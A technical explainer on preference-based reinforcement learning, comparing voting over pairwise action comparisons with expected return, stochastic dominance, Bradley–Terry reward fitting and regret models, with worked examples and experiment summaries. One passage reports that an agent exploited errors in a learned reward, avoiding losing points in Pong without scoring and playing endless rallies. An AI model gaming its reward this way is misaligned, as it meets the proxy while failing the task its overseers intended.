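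An action can win more comparisons and still have a lower expected return. Suppose one action always earns 1, and another earns 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The first wins 60% of comparisons, but the second earns 4 on average. An agent that learns from win counts will switch from the second action to the first, and its average return will fall from 4 to 1. The policy improvement theorem therefore does not apply to preferences defined by win counts.

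More roll-outs don't help, because they only make the algorithm more certain of the same answer. A sign test checks whether one action has won more often than would be likely if the two were equally good. At a significance level of 0.1, a one-sided test requires at least 8 wins out of 10 or 57 out of 100. The guaranteed reward of 1 reaches 8 out of 10 about 17% of the time, and 57 out of 100 about 76% of the time.

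This is a mistake if 10 really is ten times as good as 1. But a judge who only ranks outcomes says that the best outcome beats the middle one, without saying by how much. If the best outcome were worth 2, the gamble would average 0.8 and the sure 1 would be the right choice. The gamble is better on average only if its prize is worth more than 2.5, and comparisons between single roll-outs cannot show whether it is.

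Some of the disagreement between the two standards disappears as the policy improves. Suppose that in the two-state task the first policy chooses between c and d at random. Roll-outs that begin with b then earn 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so b beats a in exactly half the comparisons, and counting wins produces no preference even though b averages 5. But c beats d in the second state, so the next policy always takes c, and b then always beats a. Learning can remove this randomness because it comes from the agent's own policy. If the randomness comes from the environment, as it would with an unpredictable disease, the two standards can disagree permanently.

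Choosing actions by vote and choosing them by average return will agree in many tasks. If the difference between two actions' returns is distributed symmetrically around its average, the action with the higher average return wins at least as often as it loses. The two methods can disagree when one action has a small chance of a very good or very bad return.

Comparisons also leave out how much better one action is than another, which matters even when they are based on expected returns. Suppose a classifier can't distinguish between ten sample states. In nine of them, action a is better than action b by 1, and in the tenth, b is better than a by 100. Nine of the ten training examples favour a, so the classifier chooses a in all ten states, which gains 9 and loses 100 compared with choosing b. With numerical returns, a learner can weight each mistake by how much it reduces the return. According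 to Fürnkranz and colleagues, *Analysis of a Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithm* (Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos, 2010) does this by training the policy on the gap between the return of its chosen action and the best return available. The learner can't calculate that gap if a judge says only which roll-out is better.

### Stochastic dominance

Fürnkranz and colleagues used stochastic dominance to compare policies because they wanted a method that also works when some trajectories can't be compared. If all the outcomes can be ranked, one policy dominates another when, for every outcome, the first is at least as likely as the second to reach that outcome or a better one.

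Dominance leaves the sure 1 and the gamble unranked, because the sure 1 has the higher probability of earning at least 1 (100% against 40%) and the gamble has the higher probability of earning at least 10 (40% against 0%). But when one policy does dominate another, its expected return is at least as high for any rewards that give better outcomes higher numbers, so nobody has to decide what the prize is worth.

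For partly ordered outcomes, the authors use a generalisation from Massey (1987). One policy dominates another if, for every trajectory σ, its probability of producing a trajectory at least as good as σ is at least as high as the other policy's.

This version can give a strange result. For example, a treatment might have four possible outcomes. The best is a small tumour with low toxicity, and the worst is death. A small tumour with high toxicity and a large tumour with low toxicity fall in between and are incomparable with each other. Policy 1 produces the best outcome half the time and death half the time. Policy 2 produces each of the two middle outcomes half the time, so nobody dies.

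| Outcome | Policy 1: this or better | Policy 2: this or better |
|---|---|---|
| Small tumour, low toxicity | 50% | 0% |
| Small tumour, high toxicity | 50% | 50% |
| Large tumour, low toxicity | 50% | 50% |
| Death | 100% | 100% |

Policy 1 is at least as good in every row, so it dominates policy 2, although it kills half the patients. This happens because the definition leaves out the probability of survival, which is the combined probability of the three outcomes other than death. Massey's approach also allows a stricter test that includes every set of outcomes closed under improvement, meaning that if an outcome is in the set, so is everything better. Survival is such a set, and its probability is 50% under policy 1 and 100% under policy 2, so neither policy dominates under the stricter test. Fürnkranz and colleagues call their selection of sets one reasonable choice. The problem does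 not arise when all the outcomes can be ranked.

### From good actions to a good policy

Under this approach, a policy is optimal if no other policy dominates it, so there may be many optimal policies. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. To rank the remaining actions, the method removes the optimal policies, finds the undominated ones among those left, and repeats.

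With an ordinary reward function, an agent that takes an optimal action in every state follows an optimal policy. This can fail when outcomes are only partly ordered. Suppose a patient gets a mild or a strong treatment in each of two months. A mild treatment adds 3 to the tumour and nothing to toxicity. A strong treatment adds nothing to the tumour, but adds 2 to toxicity in the first month and 4 in the second.

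| First month | Second month | Added toxicity | Added tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | mild | 0 | 6 |
| mild | strong | 4 | 3 |
| strong | mild | 2 | 3 |
| strong | strong | 6 | 0 |

Of the four plans, only mild then strong is dominated, because strong then mild adds less toxicity and the same amount of tumour. Both treatments are optimal in the first month, because each begins an undominated plan, and both are optimal in the second month for the same reason. An agent that picks any optimal action each month can therefore end up with mild then strong. A fixed exchange rate between toxicity and tumour size would prevent this, because if a strong treatment is worthwhile in the second month at that rate, it is even more worthwhile in the first.

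Roll-outs would not help in this example because mild and strong are incomparable whatever the agent does in the other month. Step 3 therefore records no preference in either month, and the classifiers have no training examples.

Fürnkranz and colleagues leave open the question of when preferences between actions are enough to reconstruct a globally optimal policy. Their approach also lacks a counterpart to the Bellman equation, which in ordinary reinforcement learning relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. With such a counterpart, an agent could pass what it learns about actions in one state back to earlier states, without simulating every roll-out to the end.

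### The pendulum and the mountain car

In the first study, Fürnkranz and colleagues used two standard control problems to test whether learning from all pairs of actions is better than learning only which action is best. In one, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and a policy succeeds if the pole stays up for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds). In the other, the agent has to drive a car out of a steep valley by rocking back and forth to gain momentum, and a policy succeeds if this takes fewer than 75 steps.

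Both problems normally have three actions: full force in one direction, full force in the other, and no force. The researchers also divided the same range of force into 5, 9 and 17 levels, and added random noise to every action. They compared three methods that differ only in how they use the roll-outs:

- The best-action method comes from Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*. It uses a sample state only if one action has a significantly higher average return than every other, and trains a single classifier to predict that action.
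- The best-action-pairs method uses the same states, but turns each into preferences for the best action over each of the others, and trains pairwise classifiers on them.
- The all-pairs method is preference-based policy iteration. It records a preference whenever any two actions differ significantly.

The researchers tested 75 combinations of the number of sample states, the number of roll-outs and the significance level. They ran each combination ten times, for 750 runs per task.

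With more actions, the all-pairs method succeeded significantly more often than the other two and usually needed less simulation to reach a given success rate. As the number of actions grew, its highest success rate stayed about the same, while the other methods' success rates fell. The following table shows why, giving the share of sample states that each method could use and the average number of preferences per sample state, calculated from the shares in the paper. The best-action-pairs method has roughly the same figures as the best-action method.

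| Task | Actions | Usable states: best action | Usable states: all pairs | Preferences per state: best action | Preferences per state: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mountain car | 5 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Mountain car | 9 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 10.1 |

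When the force levels are close together, the best two actions often perform almost equally well, so no action is significantly better than all the others. The best-action method then discards the state, even if both of the top actions are clearly better than the rest. The all-pairs method keeps those comparisons. On the pendulum with nine actions, it produced about nine times as many preferences from the same roll-outs.

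The best-action-pairs method also used pairwise classifiers, but its success rate still fell as the number of actions grew. So the improvement came from the extra comparisons and not from voting itself, although a learner that only predicts the best action could not have used those comparisons.

Some of the extra preferences were probably false. Nine actions have 36 pairs, and a test at a significance level of 0.1 reports a difference in at least one in ten pairs of equally good actions. These errors aren't independent, because an unlucky batch of roll-outs makes one action look worse than all eight others. The success rates suggest that the classifiers worked despite these errors. Because the rates are averaged over many good and bad settings, they show that the all-pairs method is less sensitive to the settings, but not how the methods compare when each is tuned.

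### Comparing only two actions per state

In the experiments above, the agent tried every action in every sample state. Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested whether it could compare just two randomly chosen actions per state and visit more states instead. They tried three versions on the pendulum with five actions. In the first, the agent visited as many states as in the full method. In the second, it visited 2.5 times as many, which kept the number of tested actions the same. In the third, it visited ten times as many, which kept the number of possible preferences the same.

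The researchers found no clear difference in success rate between the full method and the two-action versions when they had the same number of preferences. With the same amount of simulation, the full method did better because it uses each batch of roll-outs in several comparisons. Trying all five actions in two states takes ten batches and gives up to 20 preferences, while trying two actions in each of five states also takes ten batches but gives at most five preferences.

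Which of these results matters depends on whether a program or a person makes the comparisons. A program can compare scores with almost no computation, so it makes sense to get as many preferences as possible out of each roll-out. If a person has to make every comparison, most of the effort goes into giving preferences, and comparing only two actions per state loses little or nothing.

### The simulated cancer trial

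The second study used the cancer model from Zhao et al., but without the hand-picked rewards. If the agent gives dose D in a month, tumour size Y and toxicity X change by

ΔY = 0.15·max(X, X₀) − 1.2·(D − 0.5), as long as the tumour is still there,

ΔX = 0.1·max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2·(D − 0.5),

where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. A tumour that has shrunk to zero doesn't come back. For a patient with a tumour of 1.5 and toxicity of 0.5, the highest dose of 1.0 shrinks the tumour to 0.975 and raises toxicity to 1.25. The lowest dose of 0.1 lets the tumour grow to 2.055 and lowers toxicity to 0.17.

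The patient's hazard rate, or risk of death at any moment, is e^(−4 + X + Y). If X + Y, the sum of tumour size and toxicity, stays at 2 for a month, the chance of dying in that month is about 13%. If it stays at 4, the chance is about 63%.

In the example above, both doses lead to the same total, 2.225, because a higher dose raises toxicity by as much as it shrinks the tumour. In general, a month's dose doesn't affect the total at the end of that month unless the tumour disappears. It affects later totals by changing how fast tumour and toxicity grow, or by eliminating the tumour so that low doses can then reduce toxicity. An agent that looked only one month ahead would have little basis for choosing a dose, so the model is a reasonable test of long-run comparisons.

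In Fürnkranz and colleagues' comparison of treatments, a trajectory in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies, and two trajectories that both end in death are incomparable. If the patient survives in both, one is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during treatment and the final tumour size. This is a Pareto comparison, so a better result on one measure cannot make up for a worse result on the other.

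The researchers simulated 1,000 patients for training, with starting values drawn at random between 0 and 2, and allowed four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. For each pair of doses in a state, they simulated ten pairs of trajectories and recorded a preference if a sign test showed that one dose won significantly more often. Although their theory compares policies by stochastic dominance, they counted wins in the experiment. They trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each of the six pairs of doses. Training lasted at most ten rounds.

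They then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, alongside four policies that each give a constant dose and one that picks doses at random. None of the six policies had both lower average toxicity and a smaller average tumour size than another. But assigning each patient one of the four constant doses by lottery could do better than the random policy on both measures, while no such lottery could do better than the learned policy on both. The learned policy's average toxicity was between those of the constant 0.4 dose and the random policy.

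The researchers also calculated each patient's probability of surviving the whole treatment, and ranked the policies by death rate. The learned policy had the best average rank, and its difference from the others was significant at the 5% level. This result is new in the 2012 paper, since Cheng and colleagues reported only toxicity and tumour size.

The death-rate result is encouraging but supports a fairly modest conclusion. The ranks show that the learned policy usually did better, but not how many lives it would save. The alternatives were also weak, since five of them ignored the patient's condition. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test an agent trained with the original rewards, including the −60 for death. Their study therefore shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment without those numbers, but not that this treatment is better than one learned with them.

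### Who made the comparisons

A program, not a person, judged the roll-outs in these two studies. It compared average returns in the pendulum and mountain car problems, and applied the Pareto rule to the simulated results in the cancer trial. The studies therefore test how well the method learns from comparisons that follow a fixed rule, and a human judge may not follow one.

A human judge could not have supplied so many comparisons either. If the agent used only one state from each of the 1,000 training patients, with six pairs of doses per state and ten pairs of trajectories per pair of doses, one round would take 60,000 comparisons and ten rounds would take 600,000. At ten seconds per comparison, the ten rounds would take about 1,700 hours.

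### Getting more out of each comparison

Preference-based policy iteration learns only about the first action in each roll-out, which may contain hundreds, so most of the information in these comparisons goes unused. In two 2013 papers, Wirth and Fürnkranz proposed two ways to learn about the later actions too. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) presents both as versions of one algorithm, every-visit preference Monte Carlo (EPMC).

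In each round, EPMC picks one starting state and generates a few trajectories from it. When a trajectory reaches a state that an earlier one in the same round has visited, the agent may try a different action there. It chooses at random, favouring actions with high estimated value but giving every action some chance. In all other states it follows its current best policy. The judge then compares every pair of trajectories, and the algorithm assigns credit at the states that both trajectories passed through but where the agent took different actions.

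The first version rests on three assumptions:

- The reason for the judge's preference lies in the shared states. This would be true if the agent behaved optimally everywhere else. The optimal policy is unknown, so the current best policy has to stand in for it.
- Some of the shared states are decisive, which means that the action in the preferred trajectory was the better one there. Before the comparison, each shared state is decisive with probability one half.
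- The probability that a trajectory wins equals the share of shared states in which it took the better action.

Suppose there are two shared states. Beforehand, the first trajectory has the better action in neither of them with probability ¼, in one with probability ½, and in both with probability ¼. Its chances of winning in these cases are 0, ½ and 1. If it wins, Bayes' rule rules out the first case and makes the other two equally likely. The probability that a particular one of the two states is decisive is then ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. For k shared states, the same calculation gives

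P(the winner's action was better in a given shared state) = (k + 1)/(2k).

With one shared state this is 1, with five it is 0.6 and with 100 it is 0.505. A single comparison of trajectories with many shared states therefore gives almost no information about any particular action, and the agent relies on many comparisons to average out the errors. The formula weights all the shared states equally, so a fatal mistake in one counts no more than a harmless choice in another.

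The algorithm stores these probabilities in a table with an entry for each state and pair of actions, and moves each entry part of the way towards every new estimate. To choose an action, it converts the pairwise probabilities into a score for each action. For m actions the formula is

score(a) = 1 / (Σ 1/P(a ≻ b) − (m − 2)), summed over every b other than a.

For the three-action example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95, the scores are 0.38 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.05 for C. B wins, as it does under weighted voting.

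The second version assumes that every step contributes about equally to a trajectory's return, so it can use the trajectory's length to estimate what fraction of the return was still to come when the agent reached a shared state. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step for keeping a pole upright, one trajectory lasts 100 steps and another lasts 50, and both pass through the same state at step 20. The first still has 80% of its length ahead and the second has 60%. Ignoring discounting, the algorithm estimates that the first trajectory's action in that state was better by a factor of about 80/60 = 1.33. The true factor is 80/30 = 2.67, because the first trajectory also earned twice as much overall. The judge has said only that the first trajectory was better, so the algorithm assumes the smallest possible difference. If the lengths suggest that the losing trajectory had the better action, the algorithm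 discards the estimate. The action with the highest average advantage over the others wins.

Wirth tested both versions on balancing a pole on a cart, the mountain car, and the acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself upwards. A program again made the comparisons, this time based on discounted returns. Each round used from two trajectories, which give one comparison, to ten, which give 45.

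| Task | First version (shared states) | Second version (equal steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | needed 15 comparisons per round to learn reliably | one per round was enough, and results were much better |
| Mountain car | slightly faster | slightly better final policy |
| Acrobot | needed 45 comparisons per round | one per round was enough, and results were much better |

With the second version, updating the policy after every comparison worked better than collecting many comparisons first. A new policy leads to new trajectories, and comparing these seems more informative than comparing more trajectories from the old policy. Updating after every comparison saves the judge's time but uses more simulation. Ten trajectories from one round give 45 comparisons if every pair is compared, but 45 rounds of two trajectories each take 90 trajectories to give the same number.

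Wirth's learning curves cover up to 800 comparisons for the mountain car and 2,000 for the acrobot, which a patient human judge could supply. But the three tasks suit the second version very well, because each gives the same reward at every step, so the length of a trajectory determines its return. Wirth argues that many real problems are similar, such as finding the shortest route or winning a game where only the final result counts. But in their survey, Wirth and colleagues say that many domains don't satisfy this assumption.

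Unlike the original method, EPMC doesn't need a simulator that can start in any state. It does need trajectories that pass through exactly the same states, which requires a limited number of distinct states. Two patients will almost never have the same tumour size and toxicity to several decimal places, so the cancer model would have to round these values into categories. The table also can't generalise to states the agent hasn't visited, which the classifiers were meant to do. Wirth chose a table to measure the effect of assigning credit separately from that of generalisation.

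### Experiments with human judges

The 2017 survey lists only three papers that learn a preference model: the one by Fürnkranz and colleagues and the two by Wirth and Fürnkranz. It also describes in detail an experiment with human judges by Kupcsik and colleagues (2015), in which the agent learned a utility function instead. A robot arm handed a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running, and the person said which of two handovers was better, sometimes adding a rating from 1 to 10. Averaged over five trials, performance improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates. According to the survey, it is unclear how many comparisons this took or how close the result was to the best possible handover.

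Wirth also used human judgments, in the form of chess annotations, but trained a function that scores positions instead of using voting. He concludes that noise is the most substantial problem with human preferences. In the voting experiments, programs made the comparisons and always applied the same rule, so the only noise came from chance events in the simulations.

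## How does learning a reward function from comparisons differ from voting?

Pairwise classifiers predict which of two actions a judge prefers, and the agent combines their predictions by vote. A reward function instead gives every option a number, and the agent looks for the option with the highest number. Both methods can learn from the same comparisons, but learning a reward function assumes that one number per option can explain them.

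### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual way to learn the numbers is to assume the Bradley–Terry model,

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where r(a) is the score of option a and σ is the logistic function. With equal scores, the judge picks either option half the time. A lead of 1 raises this to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the equivalent form that pairwise coupling uses, in which each option has a positive strength, the exponential of its score.

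Each comparison has the loss

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

which is small if the model gave the judge's answer a high probability. The scores with the lowest total loss are the ones that make the recorded answers most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose A has a score of 0, B has a score of 1, and the judge prefers A. The model assigned this preference a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. Gradient descent moves each score by the learning rate times 0.73, the probability the model assigned to the opposite preference. With a learning rate of 0.5, A rises to 0.37 and B falls to 0.63. The probability that the judge prefers A is now 0.43, and the loss is 0.84. If the judge had preferred B, each score would have moved by only 0.13, because the model had already assigned that preference a probability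 of 0.73.

### From actions to trajectories

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this model to short video clips of an agent's behaviour. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards of its steps:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(Σ r(s, a) over τ₁ − Σ r(s, a) over τ₂).

The sum also determines how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose every state has its own reward, and one clip passes through states x, y, y while the other passes through x, z, z. The reward of x cancels out, so the comparison gives no information about it. If the judge prefers the first clip, the update raises the reward of y and lowers that of z. Further comparisons, in which y and z appear alongside other states, show whether this was right. Unlike Wirth's tabular method, this one doesn't require the two clips to pass through the same state.

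Three processes ran at the same time in this study. The agent trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the predicted reward. The system sent a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, to compare. It also kept refitting the reward function, a neural network, to the person's answers. The person could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped those pairs.

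The researchers collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. They report that training on these comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, and that human answers were usually only slightly less useful than those of a program that compared true rewards. They also used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari games. The agent learned a good deal on most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

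The researchers also supplied comparisons themselves to teach three behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. Each robot behaviour took less than an hour of human time.

The simulated cancer trial would have needed far more answers from a human judge than Christiano and colleagues' experiments, in which people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but part of the reason is that a reward function can score new trajectories without asking anyone.

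This saving has a drawback, because the agent also maximises the errors in the reward function. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Both methods need new comparisons as the policy changes. In policy iteration, the old answers concern an outdated policy. In reward learning, the old answers may remain true but don't cover the situations the new policy reaches.

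### When the scores give the same ranking as the vote

If each option has its own free score, the fit works like pairwise coupling, with the judge's answers in place of the classifiers' outputs. Let w(a, b) be the number of times the judge preferred a to b, and n(a, b) the number of times the judge compared them. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in r(a) makes no difference, which gives

Σ w(a, b) = Σ n(a, b)·σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over every b other than a.

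The left side is the number of comparisons that *a* won, and the right side is the number of wins the model predicts. If the judge compared every pair equally often, the actual wins are proportional to the estimated Borda scores. The fitted scores then rank the options in the same order as weighted voting, as in pairwise coupling.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result for sports leagues in which every team plays every other equally often. According to *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), scores and predicted Borda scores also rank the options in the same order if σ is replaced by another strictly increasing function. If the function is flat in places, two options with different scores can have the same predicted Borda score.

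In the three-action example with 100 comparisons per pair, A has 110 wins, B has 140 and C has 50. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.44 for B and −0.89 for C, so an agent that maximises the learned reward picks B.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that Bradley–Terry is the only model of paired comparisons for which the number of wins is a sufficient statistic. For a given schedule of comparisons, the fit therefore depends only on each option's total wins and not on whom it beat. If A had beaten B only 30 times and C 80 times, and B had beaten C 70 times, the totals would again be 110, 140 and 50, and the fitted scores would be identical. Plain voting, however, picks the Condorcet winner, which is A in the first case and B in the second.

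When an option wins every comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss further, so it has no finite best score, as *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) points out. By contrast, its weighted count is m − 1. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the whole ranking has this problem, so in practice developers have to limit the scores. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

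The link to Borda scores also depends on each option having its own freely adjustable score. A reward function that computes scores from a few features can't adjust each option's score separately, so fitting it matches the winners' total features instead of each option's number of wins. It may then rank some options differently from the vote, even if the judge compares every pair equally often.

### Uneven comparisons

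Uneven comparisons don't distort the ranking if the Bradley–Terry model is true, because the fit accounts for each opponent's strength. In the earlier table, where B had mostly faced the weak option C, raw win rates ranked B above A. Fitting scores to that table gives the right order, with A scoring 0.41 higher than B and B scoring 0.85 higher than C. The model is only approximately true for those probabilities.

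If the model is wrong, how often each pair is compared can decide the winner. In the three-action example, suppose the judge compares A with B 1,000 times instead of 100 and gives the same proportions of answers. The model then fits A's 550 wins over B more closely and the other pairs less closely, and A's learned reward ends up 0.12 higher than B's. The two tie at 400 comparisons, so B wins below that number and A wins above it. Weighted voting still picks B because it uses the win rates, which haven't changed.

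This matters because many learners choose which pairs people compare. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way may get more information from each answer, but the designer can no longer assume that the scores reflect average win rates. In some of their tasks, it also made the agent perform worse than choosing pairs at random.

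### What a score buys

A reward function gives each option a score, so the preferences it implies are always transitive, and it needs only one number per option instead of one per pair. With a score for each step, the agent can also use the Bellman equation, which it can't do with preferences alone. Because differences between scores have a size, the agent can weigh many small losses against one large one.

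However, the sizes come entirely from the judge's inconsistency. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that either gains g or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is better if g is more than 10. As with the earlier gamble, a judge who compares single outcomes and never errs can't reveal which action is better.

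How often a Bradley–Terry judge makes mistakes depends on g. If g is 11, the judge chooses getting nothing over the gain only once in about 60,000 comparisons, and if g is 9, once in about 8,100. The two cases are easier to distinguish if all the rewards are a tenth as large, since the error rates are then 25% and 29%. Learning the sizes of the rewards therefore requires a judge who errs often enough, and at the rates given by the logistic function. If the judge made more mistakes because of tiredness, all the differences in reward would look smaller.

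### What a score cannot express

In the earlier cycle, where each action beats the next 60% of the time, a reward function learned from equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three actions the same score, and so predicts a probability of one half for every pair. Pairwise classifiers can represent the 60% exactly. The vote still ends in a tie, but a designer can see the cycle in the classifiers' outputs, while equal scores look like indifference.

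A learned reward function also makes every pair of outcomes comparable. If a physician declines to weigh toxicity against tumour size, a system that drops those comparisons will still rank the treatments, because it infers from other answers how much toxicity to accept for a given reduction in tumour size.

A sum of rewards also can't represent a judgment that depends on more than the recorded state. Suppose a physician cares only about the highest toxicity in two months of treatment. High-high, high-low and low-high are then equally bad, and low-low is better. For the first two to have the same sum, a month of high toxicity must have the same reward as a month of low toxicity, but then low-low has the same sum too. The designer can fix this by adding the highest toxicity so far to the state and penalising each increase, but has to know that the peak matters. Wirth and colleagues mention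 this kind of hidden dependence and point out that the learned function need not equal the judge's true reward, as long as it leads to the same optimal policy.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. The best policy also stays the same if every trajectory has the same length, but it can change if lengths vary. For example, if an agent earns −1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 gives it +1 per step, and it will now avoid the goal for as long as it can.

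Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. They also set the average predicted reward to zero. Knox and colleagues encountered the problem with human data. Their first set of comparisons rarely showed whether an extra step was good or bad, and policies learned from summed rewards did worse than acting at random. They then collected more comparisons, including some between clips that ended at different times.

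If the judge compares only actions in the same state, the comparisons leave even more undetermined, because each state's scores can be shifted by a different constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about answers to a single prompt. These shifts are harmless when the scores represent long-run value, since the agent only needs to compare the actions available to it, as in voting. But they matter when the scores are immediate rewards, because the agent has to decide which states are worth reaching.

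### Do people judge by summed reward?

A clip of a car speeding towards a wall may end just before the crash, so nothing bad has happened yet. In another clip, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first has the higher summed reward, although most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues use this example to argue that people judge clips by regret. In a task without chance events, a clip's regret is

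V*(first state) − (sum of rewards + V*(last state)),

where V* is the highest total reward available from a state. The regret model replaces the difference in summed reward with the difference in regret, so that P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)). For two one-step clips that start in the same state, the lower-regret clip is the one whose action has the better long-run result. A regret judge therefore gives the long-run action preferences that voting needs.

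To test the two models, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money on a grid, then asked them to compare three-move clips. The analysis used 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers knew the game's true rewards, they could calculate how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to. In the table, the typical probability is e raised to minus the loss, roughly the probability the model gave to a person's answer.

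| Preference model | Test loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Free weights on start value, reward and end value | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. In the last model, with the weight on summed reward set to 1, the value of the last state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the first state had a weight of −0.53. The regret model fixes these two weights at 1 and −1, and the summed-reward model fixes both at 0. So people counted the value of a clip's last state almost as heavily as its summed reward, but subtracted only about half the value of its first state.

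The evidence comes from a single simple game, and the researchers excluded 93 of their 143 participants for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a collision with a sheep. They also chose many pairs on which the two models make different predictions, so the gap in ordinary data may be smaller. When they learned rewards from the human answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the other model with about 18 to 91 comparisons, but both models always led to near-optimal policies with about 180 or more.

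Assuming the wrong model can be harmless. A clip's regret is the sum, over its steps, of how much each action falls short of the best one. If the judge follows the regret model, a flexible learner that assumes summed reward can fit the answers perfectly by making each step's reward the negative of its shortfall. The best possible total is then zero, and only an optimal policy achieves it. In the two-state task with x = 10, the learned rewards would be −9 for a, −10 for d, and zero for b and c, so the agent would correctly choose b and then c. This fails if the learner adds the wrong constant in a task that can end early, or if its reward function is too simple to represent the shortfalls.

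The regret model is also harder to use because its predictions depend on V*, which the learner must recompute whenever the estimated reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the whole task each time by estimating V* from a set of policies prepared in advance. In tasks with chance events, their model also assumes that the judge prefers a good decision with a bad outcome to a bad decision that paid off, which not every judge will.

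### Replacing Bradley–Terry with a plain classifier

An agent that only picks the highest-scoring option needs a correct ranking but not accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) therefore propose a simpler reward model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They split each comparison into two training examples, the winner with the label 1 and the loser with the label 0. Any standard classifier can then learn to predict from an option alone whether it wins, and the log-odds of this prediction serve as the reward.

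The classifier estimates the probability that an option wins a comparison with a typical opponent. If opponents come up equally often, it ranks the options by Borda score, as weighted voting does. Unlike the Bradley–Terry fit, the classifier does not correct for the strength of the opponents. The table shows which option each method puts first.

| Comparisons | Weighted voting | Bradley–Terry | Plain classifier |
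|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action example, 100 per pair | B | B | B |
| The same, but 1,000 for A against B | B | A | A |
| Earlier table, where B mostly faced C | A | A | B |

Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two sets of prompts. They used a separate reward model in place of human judges to compare pairs of answers, and added errors to its comparisons, more often when the two answers were close in quality. They then used each learned reward function to pick the best of 500 new answers to a prompt, and scored the chosen answer with the model that had replaced the human judges.

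The classifiers generally chose better answers than the Bradley–Terry model, and their performance fell less as the researchers added errors, but Bradley–Terry was better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated errors followed the logistic function, so the Bradley–Terry assumption was true in these tests. The classifiers' advantage must therefore have come from learning more reliably from noisy data. The tests can't show what happens when real people violate the assumption.

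The researchers also compared answers to different prompts. This improved the results, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated judge made fewer mistakes. These comparisons also help determine the separate constant for each prompt. They may be much harder for a person than for a program, for example when comparing a good poem with a mediocre recipe.

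### How many comparisons does it take?

According to Sun and colleagues, learning a separate score for each of N options from random comparisons, without using the options' features, takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Data sets for language models often have only N/2, because each answer appears in a single comparison. A learner can then score the answers only by generalising from their features, so the result depends on the features as well as on the judge.

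For tasks with many steps, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how much a learner loses when it doesn't observe a reward at every step. If it observes only the total reward of each trajectory, their algorithm needs a number of trajectories that grows roughly as

C·H³/ε²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and C measures how varied the situations are that different policies can reach. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight, and halving the shortfall multiplies it by four. The bound also grows with the complexity of the reward and value functions that the learner considers. The paper claims equivalent efficiency for comparisons between trajectories if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

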